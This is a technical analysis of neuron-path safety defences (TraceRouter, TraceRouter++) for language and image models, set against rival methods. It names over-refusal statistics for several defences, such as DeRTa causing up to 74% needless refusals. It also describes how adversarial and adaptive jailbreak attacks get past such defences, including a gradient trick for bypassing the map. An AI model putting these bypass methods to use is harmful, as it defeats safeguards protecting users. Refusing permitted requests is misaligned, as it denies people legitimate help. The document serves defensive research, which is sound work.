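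| Separate routes: s to m, and r to n | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Joining routes: s and r both feed m | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Crossed routes: s feeds the output and m, r feeds only m | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

(In the last row, m = 0.2s + 0.4r and the output is 0.4s + m, with s and r both at 1.)

Suppressing units in both layers works better than suppressing the best single unit only with crossed routes. Tracing doesn't help with the separate routes, which are the closest match to a detour. Zeroing s leaves n unchanged, so n gets a feature influence score (FIS) of zero and never joins the traced path. A trace from s can block a detour only if the detour passes through neurons that also depend on s.

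### Suppressing the sources alone

Shi and colleagues' argument has four premises. Localised defences let harmful content through under attack and damage ordinary abilities. Suppressing the source neurons alone works less well than suppressing the whole traced path. Suppressing random paths doesn't work, so the choice of path matters. Finally, the traced neurons form a tree, which the researchers take as direct evidence that harm spreads through a sparse hierarchy.

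In TraceRouter++, Shi and colleagues report that targeting the path worked better than targeting the source neurons on all three kinds of model. The neuron-level version had some success on standard tests but did much worse under prefill attacks on language models and under P4D, a set of adversarial prompts for image generators. These results are evidence that targeting the source neurons alone is not enough.

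It's weaker evidence that the features are not enough, because zeroing a few source neurons can leave most of a feature in place. A fairer test of locality would subtract the selected features themselves.

The comparison in the second paper also changes two things at once, because the neuron-level version suppresses activations while TraceRouter++ shifts them towards harmless values. The type of edit matters a lot. Using the same path-finding method on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, Shi and colleagues measured a defence success rate (DSR) of 74.2% with a "hard intervention" and 99.5% with the usual final step.

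### Random paths

In the first paper, Shi and colleagues suppressed random paths whose neurons had activations about as large as the traced ones. In the second, they applied the new final step to random paths at the same strength as in the full method. All values are DSR percentages.

| Model and method | No defence | Random paths | Traced path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, TraceRouter | 82.2 | 68.7 | 99.2 |
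| Stable Diffusion 1.4, TraceRouter++ | 82.2 | 84.7 | 99.3 |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, TraceRouter++ | 63.2 | 62.8 | 99.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, TraceRouter++ | 49.0 | 51.0 | 99.4 |

These results show that an edit of this size does not by itself make a model safer. The first paper's control is more careful because it matches the neurons by activity. Its random edit made the model produce more nudity, probably because TraceRouter's default setting multiplies the selected neurons by −1, which is more disruptive than switching them off.

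But a random control is a weak test. If harmful content sat in a few units, we would expect the same result, because random neurons would mostly miss those units. A method that works in a single layer also passes this test. *OrthoEraser* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as TraceRouter, removed selected features at one layer of Stable Diffusion's text encoder. The nudity detector's count on a standard set of prompts fell from 646 to 5. Suppressing a random set of the same size lowered it only to 598. Amplifying the selected features raised the count to 691, so they also influence the output in the other direction.

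### The tree diagrams

Diagrams in both papers show a harmful feature at the onset layer branching into a few neurons in the next layer, which branch again in the layer after that. Shi and colleagues describe the first diagram as direct structural evidence that harm follows sparse "critical routing paths" rather than diffuse activity across whole layers.

The diagram looks sparse because the algorithm keeps only the K highest-scoring neurons in every later layer. It would look sparse even if the sources affected every neuron in the model. The algorithm also never measures the effect of one later neuron on another, so the branches are not evidence of such effects.

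For example, suppose zeroing the source changes neuron A at layer 4 and neuron B at layer 5 by 1 each. The source may have affected B through A or affected both directly, and their FIS values are the same either way. Zeroing A separates the two cases, because B changes by 1 in the first and by 0 in the second. With 20 traced neurons in each of nine later layers, this would take 180 extra runs per prompt, which is feasible for a small text encoder.

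Some of the tree might also be the same neuron appearing at several layers. The traced neurons in Stable Diffusion's text encoder appear to be residual-stream coordinates. If so, zeroing coordinate 12 at layer 3 also changes coordinate 12 at layer 4, unless layer 4 happens to compensate. If many traced neurons are just the source coordinates reappearing, the path is closer to one location measured at ten layers. Shi and colleagues could check this by counting the traced neurons that share a coordinate with a source, but neither paper gives that count.

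### Path or dose?

The path edit is much larger than the source edit, even if every link is real. In Stable Diffusion's text encoder, the path edit changes neurons in ten layers, while the source edit changes them in one. Later edits along the path can also remove what earlier ones missed.

Halving K caused losses, as one would expect if a larger edit is simply more effective. Doubling K brought no gain, but this is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the DSR was already above 99% and had almost no room to rise.

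Four controls would do more to separate the explanations:

| Control | If the traced links matter | If mainly the size of the edit matters |
|---|---|---|
| Change more neurons in the onset layer until the edit costs as much image quality or accuracy as the path edit | Still clearly worse than the path | About as good as the path |
| In each layer, choose neurons that respond to harmful prompts, without tracing them from the sources | Worse than the traced neurons | About as good |
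| Change the traced neurons in only one later layer | Nearly as good, if the path carries all the harm through that layer | Much worse |
| Zero the sources but hold the traced neurons at their normal values | Harmful output returns | Harmful output stays low |

The third control follows from Shi and colleagues' description of their method, which they say "physically severs" the flow of harm. If it does, editing one layer should be enough. If the method has to edit every layer, either each edit is incomplete or some of the harm passes outside the traced neurons at each layer.

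The reduced scores in TraceRouter++ come close to the second control. Leaving out the change term weakened the defence only slightly on LLaMA3 and Stable Diffusion, so on those models the defence hardly depends on the links. It weakened the defence much more on LLaVA, but this shows only that tracing selects better neurons, which could also be true if the harmful content sat in a set of separate units.

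### How far a single feature goes

Single Neuron-based Concept Erasure (SNCE) is a strong example for the view that harmful content sits in a few units. He, Weng and colleagues (2025) tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *A Single Neuron Works*. Their "neuron" is a feature of a sparse autoencoder trained on the ninth layer of the text encoder, and its direction can involve all 768 neurons of that layer. The claim is therefore about locality in features, not in single neurons in the ordinary sense.

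For each concept, He et al. had a language model write 100 pairs of prompts, such as "a photo of a naked woman" and "a photo of a woman". They kept only the features that fired on the prompts with the concept and never on those without it, which is stricter than TraceRouter's difference of averages. They then ranked these features by how often they fired multiplied by how strongly, and subtracted a multiple of the top ones from the activations.

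With one feature, the detector's count fell from 646 to 25. With ten, it fell to 23, and with twenty, to 17. The first feature alone achieved almost 99% of the reduction from all twenty. This is hard to reconcile with the view that nudity depends on many units in many layers, at least in ordinary prompts.

The next table compares SNCE with OrthoEraser and TraceRouter. Ring-A-Bell is another set of adversarial prompts. All values are DSR in per cent.

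| Method | Layers changed | Ordinary nudity prompts | P4D | Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | None | 82.2 | 1.3 | 16.9 |
| SNCE | 9 | 98.5 | 57.4 | 93.7 |
| OrthoEraser | 10 | not reported as DSR | 65.4 | 97.3 |
| TraceRouter | 3 and later | 99.2 | 74.8 | 98.7 |

He and colleagues used 931 ordinary prompts, 151 from P4D and 79 from Ring-A-Bell. If Shi and colleagues used the same sets, as their identical scores for the undefended model suggest, SNCE failed on about 14 ordinary prompts and TraceRouter on about 7. When Shi and colleagues repeated the TraceRouter test with five random seeds, it averaged 98.8% with a standard deviation of 0.7, so it does not clearly differ from SNCE on these prompts. The gap on P4D is much larger, with about 64 failures for SNCE and 38 for TraceRouter, and it remained in the repeated test, where TraceRouter averaged 73.5%.

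OrthoEraser closes nearly half of the P4D gap while editing only one layer. On Ring-A-Bell, it scores 97.3%, slightly above TraceRouter's five-seed average of 96.5%. Its results also weaken the premise that local edits must damage ordinary images. Before removing the harmful features, OrthoEraser finds the harmless features that the removal would disturb most and removes any part of the edit that points in their directions. Shi, Wu and colleagues report an FID of 1.15, where lower means less change to ordinary pictures, compared with 16.24 in the first TraceRouter paper. TraceRouter quotes an FID of 16.64 for SNCE, which comes from SNCE's twenty-feature setting. With one feature, SNCE's FID was 15.85, slightly better than TraceRouter's.

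OrthoEraser uses the same sensitivity score as TraceRouter to choose a layer, but it picks the highest peak, layer 10, instead of the first peak. Applying its edit at layer 3 left 24 detections, compared with 5 at layer 10. The first TraceRouter paper found the opposite, that starting at the highest peak made the model less safe than no defence. Harmful content is evidently still easy to remove late in the encoder, which is consistent with the joining routes in the first table.

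One OrthoEraser result is evidence against harmful content sitting entirely in a few features. After removing the protected directions from its edit, the method has to subtract three times the harmful features' contribution, because smaller multiples let some harmful content through. If those features held the whole concept, subtracting their contribution once should be nearly enough. The extra strength may cancel part of the signal that the autoencoder didn't capture, or it may make up for what the edit lost when the protected directions were removed.

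### Why adversarial prompts get through

The gap on P4D is consistent with Shi and colleagues' explanation that harmful content takes a detour, but doesn't show that it does. P4D is a public set of prompts that predates SNCE, so nobody wrote its prompts to get around SNCE's particular features. Those prompts may express nudity through features that the prompt pairs never activated. In that case the defence could stay in one layer but would need a more varied set of features.

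The suppressed units may also switch back on, in which case the harmful content returns through the same units rather than by another path. *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models* (2024) examined image networks after a different kind of defence, which retrains the model to forget a concept. The neurons for the concept were inactive on normal prompts, but adversarial prompts reactivated them, and they were consistently more sensitive to the attack than other neurons. SNCE could have a similar weakness, since its formula, as written, calculates the amount to subtract from the feature using the concept words rather than the current prompt. If a prompt activated the feature unusually strongly, some of it would remain after the subtraction. Measuring the feature's strength after the edit, on the P4D prompts that succeed, would show whether the content returned through the same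 feature or by another path.

The path-based method does better on newer image models. On FLUX.1 Dev, SNCE raised the DSR on ordinary nudity prompts from 70.4% to 80.2%, while TraceRouter++ raised it to 93.5%. TraceRouter++ also led by 10.0 points on AltDiffusion and 4.4 points on Show-o2. However, He and colleagues tested SNCE only on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so Shi and colleagues had to adapt this rival method to the newer models themselves, and they don't describe how they tuned it.

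### Local in which units?

Whether a concept sits in a few units also depends on what counts as a unit. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) argues that editing neurons is too imprecise because each neuron carries several concepts, and recommends editing sparse-autoencoder features instead. On this view, neuron-level defences fail because they use the wrong units, and adding more layers wouldn't fix that.

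Training an autoencoder can itself localize a concept. *SAEmnesia* trains its autoencoder with concept labels, which forces each concept into a single feature. The same concept in the same image model may therefore take twenty features in one autoencoder and one in another, so a finding that a single feature controls nudity partly reflects the autoencoder.

Even if a concept depends on a small share of a model's weights, those weights may not all be in one place. In *ConceptPrune*, Chavhan and colleagues erased concepts from image generators by removing about 0.12% of the weights, and they report that the result resists several attacks. In a model with a billion weights, that is 1.2 million, which could be spread over many layers.

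### How concentrated is refusal?

All of these single-layer results come from image generators. The closest evidence for language models is about refusal, which is a response to harmful requests and may be organised differently from harmful content itself. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) studied four open models to find which attention and MLP blocks build up the signal that leads a model to refuse.

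Intervening on roughly a quarter to a half of the blocks before a chosen layer produced most or all of the effect of intervening on the whole signal. As a control, Siu and colleagues intervened only on the blocks they had left out. This did almost nothing in two models but had a noticeable effect in the other two, so those two appear to store some of the signal redundantly.

Refusal in these models thus depends on blocks in several layers, rather than on a few units or evenly on the whole network. This favours Shi and colleagues' view, although each block contains many neurons and the study doesn't test whether one block passes the signal to the next. Siu and colleagues also found that the blocks write most strongly to different coordinates of the residual stream, and that the refusal signal emerges from their sum. A trace that starts from a few coordinates in one early layer could miss much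 of what later blocks add independently.

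## Changing the traced neurons to prevent harmful output

The tracing stage produces a short list of neurons in each layer, and the final stage changes their values while the model runs. TraceRouter multiplies each value by a constant, while TraceRouter++ replaces it with a value the neuron has when the model processes harmless prompts. Both methods change the values on every input because neither has a detector for harmful requests.

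### Reversing the sign

In the first paper, Shi and colleagues split a layer's activation vector Z into the traced neurons, Z_P, and the remaining neurons, Z_R. They then compute

Z̃ = (1 − λ) Z_P + Z_R

Setting λ = 0 leaves the traced neurons unchanged, and λ = 1 sets them to zero. The default for Stable Diffusion is λ = 2, which multiplies them by −1, so an activation of 3 becomes −3. The paper calls this "suppression" and describes it as severing a circuit, but only λ = 1 fits that description.

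The next table shows the effect of λ on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its caption, and higher is better.

| λ | Traced neurons multiplied by | DSR on nudity prompts (%) | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 82.2 | 31.34 |
| 1 | 0 | 92.8 | 31.29 |
| 2 | −1 | 99.2 | 31.27 |
| 3 | −2 | 99.7 | 29.32 |
| 4 | −3 | 99.8 | 28.87 |
| 5 | −4 | 99.8 | 28.52 |

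When the traced neurons are removed, 7.2% of the prompts still produce harmful output, compared with 0.8% when the neurons' sign is reversed. If the harmful content depended entirely on these neurons, removing them should have been enough. Suppose the traced neurons contribute 2 to a harmful signal and other neurons contribute 1. Removing the traced neurons leaves 1, while reversing them gives −2 + 1 = −1. Because reversal also cancels the contribution from the other neurons, the defence can succeed even if the trace has missed some of the neurons that contribute to the harm.

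If the same residual-stream coordinate is on the path at successive layers, the second reversal undoes the first. A value of 2 becomes −2 and then 2 again, unless the layer in between changes it. With λ = 5, the value carried forward would grow by a factor of more than 260,000 over nine layers, which would surely ruin the image. But the CLIP score falls only to 28.52, so either few traced coordinates repeat from layer to layer, or the edit acts on something other than the running sum.

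### Does the mathematics guarantee the result?

In an appendix, Shi and colleagues argue that the edit must reduce harm while sparing ordinary abilities. Let L measure harmful output, for example as the probability of a harmful word, and let ∇L be its gradient with respect to the activations. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

L(Z̃) ≈ L(Z) − λ ∇L · Z_P

The edit therefore reduces harm if ∇L · Z_P is positive. To show that it is positive, the paper states that the feature influence score (FIS) is proportional to the expected change in the output. However, FIS includes neither the output nor the direction of a neuron's change. For example, two traced neurons might both have the value 2, with gradients of 0.3 and −0.5. Then ∇L · Z_P = 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4, and the edit makes harmful output more likely.

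They could have checked this premise directly with attribution patching, but the paper reports no such measurement.

The approximation also requires the change to be small, whereas λ = 2 moves each neuron by twice its own value. The appendix offers three reasons for ignoring the higher-order terms:

- The Top-K autoencoder keeps the edited vector small. But Top-K limits the number of active features, whereas Z_P consists of ordinary neurons, and FIS favours neurons with large values.
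- Functions such as ReLU and SwiGLU are locally linear. This is true of ReLU away from zero, but SwiGLU is curved, and so are attention and normalisation.
- The harmful direction is orthogonal to the directions in which the model is strongly curved. The paper asserts this without measuring it.

The sweep over λ gives a rough check of the linear account. The CLIP score fell by 0.05 at λ = 1, so a linear effect would lower it by 0.10 at λ = 2 and 0.15 at λ = 3. It actually fell by 0.07 and 2.02. For this measure of ability, the linear account is roughly right at the default setting of λ = 2 but underestimates the fall by a factor of 13 at λ = 3.

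The argument about ordinary abilities has a more basic flaw. It requires the gradient of an ability measure to have a dot product of almost zero with Z_P, which Shi and colleagues infer from Z_P and Z_R being nearly orthogonal. But two vectors that share no nonzero coordinates are always exactly orthogonal, whichever neurons are selected. For example, if Z = (3, 4) and the first neuron is traced, then Z_P = (3, 0) and Z_R = (0, 4), and their dot product is 0. If the ability gradient is (0.2, 0.1), its dot product with Z_P is still 0.6. Random paths are also orthogonal to the rest of the layer, and reversing them made Stable Diffusion less safe.

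Leaving Z_R unchanged at one layer doesn't keep it unchanged in later layers, either. Suppose a neuron in the next layer averages the two values in this example. The average is normally 3.5 but falls to 0.5 when the first value changes sign, even if that neuron isn't on the traced path. The appendix concludes that the method maximises the safety gained for the ability lost, but the derivation doesn't compare the method with any other edit.

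### Matching harmless values

For TraceRouter++, Shi and colleagues collect each traced neuron's values on unsafe prompts and on a reference set of harmless ones. They replace a new value v with

T(v) = F_safe⁻¹(F_unsafe(v))

F_unsafe(v) is the share of the unsafe values at or below v, and F_safe⁻¹ returns the harmless value at the same rank. Five invented values from each set are enough to show how it works:

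| Share of values at or below | Unsafe prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0 |
| 40% | 3 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 4 | 1 |
| 80% | 6 | 2 |
| 100% | 9 | 3 |

Of the unsafe values, 80% are at or below 6, so a value of 6 becomes 2. A value of 4 becomes 1. The values keep their order, but all of them now fall within the neuron's range on harmless prompts.

This comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another while moving the values as little as possible. For a single neuron, matching ranks minimizes the average squared distance moved. For several neurons, matching ranks separately can give each neuron the right distribution but produce the wrong combinations of values. Suppose two neurons are at (2, 2) or (4, 4) on unsafe prompts and at (0, 1) or (1, 0) on harmless ones, each half the time. The map sends 2 to 0 and 4 to 1 for both neurons, which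 gives (0, 0) or (1, 1). Each neuron is now at 0 half the time, as on harmless prompts, but neither pair occurs on those prompts.

Shi and colleagues found that the mismatch after the mapping was 0.111% for neurons considered separately and 33.05% for their joint distribution. They don't define what these are percentages of, but they acknowledge that the joint mismatch is not negligible.

They also concede that their two theorems don't cover the method they use. The first shows that separate maps give the best joint map, but only if the neurons vary independently. The second shows that the exact joint map moves the activations as little as possible, but the method uses separate maps, which may not match the joint distribution. They note that the method leaves unselected neurons unchanged only at the point of intervention, since later layers can mix them with changed ones. The same objection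 undermines the first paper's argument, and they say that only experiments can show whether the model keeps its ordinary abilities. They are less careful in the conclusion, where they state that the theory proves that aligning distributions along paths is the most effective approach to safety.

One can also vary the strength of the map:

h̃ = (1 − λ) h + λ T(h)

If T(h) is zero, this is TraceRouter's formula. TraceRouter at λ = 2 therefore moves each neuron twice the distance to its target of zero, while TraceRouter++ at its default of λ = 1 stops at the target. On LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, going further had a clear cost:

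| λ | Average DSR (%) | Accuracy on knowledge test (%) | Needless refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.2 | 71.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 82.8 | 71.5 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 99.5 | 71.1 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 99.6 | 70.3 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 99.9 | 68.5 | 12.4 |

### What happens to a harmless input?

The map treats every value as if it came from an unsafe prompt. In the five-value example, a harmless prompt might give the neuron a value of 2. Only 20% of the unsafe values are that low, so the map returns 0. If values below the unsafe range are mapped to the lowest harmless value, the five harmless values 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 become 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.5. Their mean falls from 1.3 to 0.1, and nearly all the differences between them disappear.

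The loss is greatest for the neurons that best distinguish harmful from harmless prompts. If a neuron's value is lower for every harmless prompt than for any harmful one, the map changes its values for all harmless prompts to the same number. The damage to the model then depends on whether the model uses the variation in that neuron for anything else.

At the other extreme, the map hardly changes a neuron with the same distribution on both kinds of prompt. This partly makes up for FIS's tendency to pick neurons that are highly active on all text. It may also help explain why TraceRouter++ still worked well on Stable Diffusion even when the onset layer was badly chosen, and why choosing neurons by frequency alone did so well on LLaMA3.

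A similar problem can arise within a single harmful prompt. Suppose an edit at one layer lowers a neuron from 6 to 2, and the value reaches the next layer unchanged. If that layer uses the same map, the value drops again, from 2 to 0. To avoid this, Shi and colleagues would have to collect the later layer's values with the earlier edits in place, but they don't describe doing so.

The choice of harmless prompts also matters because they define the target. Shi and colleagues built this reference set themselves and kept it separate from the test prompts. Enlarging it beyond the default raised the DSR on LLaMA3 by only 0.1 points, while accuracy on the knowledge test fell from 71.1% to 70.8%. They varied the set's size but not its subject matter, so it is unclear how much the defence depends on its topics.

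### Results by type of model

The table gives DSR in per cent. All TraceRouter figures come from the second paper, which averages five runs for most tests.

| Model | Test | No defence | Best other method | TraceRouter | TraceRouter++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | Five text attacks | 63.2 | 98.8 (HumorReject) | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Five text attacks | 6.6 | 96.6 (HumorReject) | 97.8 | 98.8 |
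| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Text attacks alongside pictures | 48.3 | 98.7 (SafePTR) | 97.5 | 98.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Requests hidden in pictures | 49.0 | 98.4 (SafePTR) | 98.6 | 99.4 |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | Text attacks alongside pictures | 41.7 | 87.4 (SafePTR) | 95.3 | 96.7 |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | Requests hidden in pictures | 46.6 | 96.4 (SafePTR) | 98.6 | 99.6 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | Text attacks alongside pictures | 27.3 | 89.9 (SafePTR) | 92.7 | 94.1 |
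| DeepSeek-VL2 | Requests hidden in pictures | 45.6 | 90.2 (SafePTR) | 94.4 | 96.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Nudity | 82.2 | 98.5 (SNCE) | 98.8 | 99.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Violence | 59.9 | 85.8 (RECE) | 93.2 | 96.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | P4D | 1.3 | 57.4 (SNCE) | 73.5 | 76.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Ring-A-Bell | 16.9 | 93.7 (SNCE) | 96.5 | 98.0 |

HumorReject trains a model to deflect harmful requests with humour. SafePTR works on the internal representations of individual tokens, and RECE edits the weights of an image generator.

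TraceRouter++ has the highest average in every row, but some leads are tiny, and its 0.1-point lead over SafePTR on LLaVA is effectively a tie. It leads by much more on violent pictures (10.3 points) and P4D (18.6 points). P4D is still its weakest result, since about a quarter of those prompts produce nudity even with the defence. The rival methods' scores have no measure of variation, and Shi and colleagues describe several as reported results, so the test conditions may have differed.

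The averages for requests hidden in pictures understate how much TraceRouter++ helps, because three of the ten categories leave little room for improvement. Unprotected LLaVA already scores 100% on legal opinions, 100% on financial advice and 92% on health questions. Its average is 49.0% over all ten categories but 28.3% over the other seven, which include malware and physical harm. TraceRouter++ raises the average for those seven to 99.3%.

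TraceRouter++ improves on TraceRouter by 0.3 to 2.9 points in these tests. The transport map therefore adds little safety beyond what reversing the sign achieves. The "hard intervention" that did poorly on LLaMA3 apparently sets the same neurons to zero, and it reached only 77.4% on LLaVA. In these models, too, the neurons seem to be useful mainly as a place from which to push the model, rather than as parts whose removal stops harm. (In another test in the second paper, suppressing the paths even lowered the DSR of both models.)

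### Ordinary abilities and needless refusals

Shi and colleagues report that TraceRouter++ reduces accuracy only slightly. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, LLaMA3's accuracy falls from 71.5% to 71.1% and Mistral's from 63.0% to 62.4%. On questions about pictures, accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points for LLaVA, 0.5 for MiniGPT-4 and 0.1 for DeepSeek-VL2. MiniGPT-4 answers only 16.0% correctly without TraceRouter++, so its accuracy had little room to fall. The researchers therefore added DeepSeek-VL2, which starts at 78.7%.

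Some other defences make the models refuse far more harmless requests. The table shows the share of needless refusals on XSTest. DeRTa and DeepAug, like HumorReject, change the model through further training, while circuit breakers disrupt the internal representations linked to harmful output.

| Method | LLaMA3 (%) | Mistral (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| TraceRouter++ | 3.5 | 2.3 |
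| TraceRouter | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Circuit breakers | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| HumorReject | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| DeRTa | 27.6 | 74.4 |
| DeepAug | 39.6 | 62.0 |

These results are good, particularly for a method that edits every input. They also suggest that the map's distortion of harmless values matters less in practice than one might expect from the five-value example. But the ability tests for language models are all multiple-choice, and a model can often still pick the right option after its writing has gotten worse.

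TraceRouter++ also makes the model slower. A request takes 1,126 milliseconds instead of 874, an increase of 28.8%, although memory use barely changes.

### Figures that differ between the papers

The second paper reruns TraceRouter and often reports different results. Most of the safety scores are slightly lower. For example, the average on Mistral falls from 98.8% to 97.8%. The standard deviation over five runs is 0.9 points, so ordinary variation could explain the difference.

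The image-quality figures are harder to reconcile. The first paper gives TraceRouter an FID of 16.24, and the second gives 8.95. FID depends on what the defended model's pictures are compared with. In the second paper, Shi and colleagues compare them with the original model's pictures, but the first paper doesn't specify the comparison. If it used real photographs, the same edit could easily have produced both numbers. However, the unprotected model would then also have an FID, and the first paper's table leaves that entry blank.

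TraceRouter's CLIP score fell from 31.27 to 30.75, nearly four times the standard deviation over five runs. A different comparison set also can't explain this fall, because the CLIP score compares each picture with its caption. The accuracy of unmodified MiniGPT-4 on the same picture questions dropped from 23.78% to 16.0%, so other parts of the set-up had changed too.

The number 16.24 appears again in the second paper, as the FID of an alternative final step called linear steering. The same row lists linear steering's DSR on Stable Diffusion as 72.2%, which is worse than no defence. In the first paper, 72.20% was the DSR when Shi and colleagues amplified TraceRouter's paths instead of suppressing them. The two matches may be a coincidence, or the row may contain figures from the earlier experiments. The safest comparison of image quality uses the second paper's own figures for the two methods,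 8.95 and 8.62, which are close.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

Most of these tests use attacks designed without knowledge of the defence. A determined attacker would try prompts on the defended model and keep the ones that work. In an appendix to the second paper, Shi and colleagues ran one gradient-based attack this way. The attack adds a string of text to a harmful request, and they scored each candidate string on the model with TraceRouter++ running.

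| Model | Standard attack, no defence | Standard attack, TraceRouter++ | Adapted attack, no defence | Adapted attack, TraceRouter++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 88 | 99.0 | 58.4 | 73.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 4 | 99.4 | 4.8 | 52.4 |

On Mistral, the share of successful attacks rises from 0.6% to 47.6%. The undefended model scores about the same against both versions of the attack, so the adaptation must account for nearly all of the rise. On LLaMA3, the undefended model also does much worse in the second test, so the attack itself was stronger and the fall from 99.0% to 73.4% has more than one cause. The defence still helps both models, but its near-perfect scores apply only to attackers who don't adapt.

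Even the adapted scores may overstate how well the defense works. A map built from a finite sample of values is a step function, so its gradient is zero between steps, and the attack gets no guidance from the traced neurons. An attacker could avoid this by ignoring the map when computing gradients while still scoring candidates on the defended model. Shi and colleagues describe scoring candidates this way but don't mention ignoring the map when computing gradients.

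They didn't adapt any attacks to the defended image-reading models or image generators, and the first paper has no adapted attacks. They show one failure on LLaMA3 at the default strength, where a prompt that supplied the opening of a compliant answer and banned the usual refusal phrases overcame the defence.

### Editing the features directly

TraceRouter uses a sparse autoencoder to choose neurons but doesn't edit the autoencoder's features, whereas *REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) edits features using an autoencoder at every layer. The main model in *REINS* is Qwen3.5-4B-Base, which has had little training to refuse harmful requests.

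For each prompt, they let the unmodified model write up to 32 tokens. They select the words in this opening that also appear in the prompt, excluding common words, and measure how much each feature supports them. To do this, they multiply the feature's strength by the gradient of the words' log-probability. Unlike FIS, this measure has a sign and is linked to the output, but it reflects the answer's topic as much as its harmfulness. They then weight the scores to spare features linked to refusal, and set the 12 highest-scoring features to zero throughout the answer.

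They also strengthen features that are more active in refusals than in either neutral or harmful answers. For a feature that averages 4 in refusals, 1 in neutral answers and 2.5 in harmful ones, the margin is 4 − 2.5 = 1.5. They multiply the margin by 5.5 and add the result, here 8.25, during the first eight tokens. The final version for this model strengthens only two features.

The test prompts were harmful requests disguised as plausible tasks, such as research or fiction. Ding and colleagues revised them until the unmodified model usually complied. The results below are percentages, except the writing score, which comes from the conversation test MT-Bench.

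| Measure | No defence | REINS | REINS with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 90.3 | 26.3 | 26.7 |
| Clear refusals | 3.7 | 63.7 | 62.7 |
| Broken or unusable answers | 0.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Accuracy on MMLU-Pro | 50.0 | 45.4 | 49.9 |
| Writing score | 7.25 | 3.15 | 7.22 |
| Needless refusals on matched safe prompts | 3.67 | 22.33 | 4.67 |

A harmful-answer rate of 26.3% is equivalent to a DSR of 73.7%, which is well below TraceRouter++'s scores on LLaMA3 and Mistral. These results aren't comparable, because Ding and colleagues used a model with weaker safety training and prompts chosen to defeat it. On three other sets of harmful requests, REINS reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 7%, compared with 49–57% without a defence. It was much less effective on the small instruction-trained model Gemma-3-1B-IT, where the rate fell only from 82.0% to 51.7%.

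The two halves of the method worked less well alone than together. Zeroing the harmful features reduced harmful answers, but the model often gave something other than a refusal. Strengthening the refusal features still left many harmful answers. Similarly, in TraceRouter, removing the chosen neurons had less effect than pushing them in a particular direction.

REINS also shows that a multiple-choice test can miss a large drop in writing quality. Without the gate, accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by less than a tenth, while the writing score fell by more than half. Shi and colleagues report no comparable writing test for TraceRouter++, so its effect on ordinary conversation is largely unknown.

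The same caution applies to safety scores. Ding and colleagues count broken answers separately. One rival method they tested reduced harmful answers to 0% on one set of prompts, but only because all of its answers were broken. TraceRouter++ uses only two final labels, defended and unsafe, so it would probably count broken text as a successful defence.

The gate determines whether the edits are applied. It averages the prompt's feature strengths and measures how closely they match a pattern that separates harmful from harmless prompts. In the main test, it opened for 99.3% of harmful prompts and 3.5% of harmless ones, which is why it restored nearly all the lost ability. However, those prompts came from the same sources as those used to set the gate, and Ding and colleagues didn't test attacks designed to keep it closed. A similar gate could keep the TraceRouter++ map from affecting harmless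 inputs, but it would also give attackers a single check to defeat.

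## Telling features that carry harm from features that recognise it

REINS sets one group of features to zero and strengthens another, because the features that respond to a harmful request don't all push the model in the same direction. TraceRouter treats every traced neuron as part of the route that carries the harm. The results on image generators fit that assumption fairly well, but one of Shi and colleagues' own tests on language models is evidence against it.

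### Four roles

Suppose someone asks a language model how to make a nerve agent at home. A feature that is active while the model handles this request could have any of four roles:

- Topic: it represents nerve agents.
- Recognition: it marks the request as harmful, whatever the weapon.
- Refusal: it makes the model more likely to decline.
- Harmful content: it helps the model write the instructions.

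One feature can have several of these roles, but they predict different results when someone changes its strength:

| Role | Defence success rate (DSR) if weakened | DSR if strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Unclear | Unclear |
| Recognition | Falls | Rises |
| Refusal | Falls | Rises |
| Harmful content | Rises | Falls |

The effect of suppressing a topic feature is hard to predict. Without the feature, the model may be unable to write harmful instructions, but it may also fail to recognise that they are harmful.

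In an image generator, whose text encoder never declines a request, recognition and harmful content largely coincide.

### Why the scores can select all four

ΔWFS, the score TraceRouter uses to choose features, compares a feature's average strength on harmful and harmless prompts. In this invented example, all four features are inactive on harmless prompts, so ΔWFS equals the average strength on harmful ones. The last two columns show that average for a model that refuses 80% of harmful prompts and one that refuses 20%.

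| Feature | Strength when the model refuses | Strength when it complies | ΔWFS at 80% refusals | ΔWFS at 20% refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Recognition | 4 | 1 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Refusal | 5 | 0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Harmful content | 0 | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

All the scores are positive, and the ranking depends on how often the model refuses. In a well-trained model, the refusal feature ranks first and the harmful-content feature last. If the researchers record activations only while the model reads the prompt, a feature that fires only as the model writes the instructions won't appear.

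Measuring activations at different tokens can also give different directions. *HARC* (2026) takes 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts and subtracts their average activations at two positions. The difference at the last token of the user's instruction gives a "harmfulness" direction, and the difference at a token after the instruction gives a "refusal" direction.

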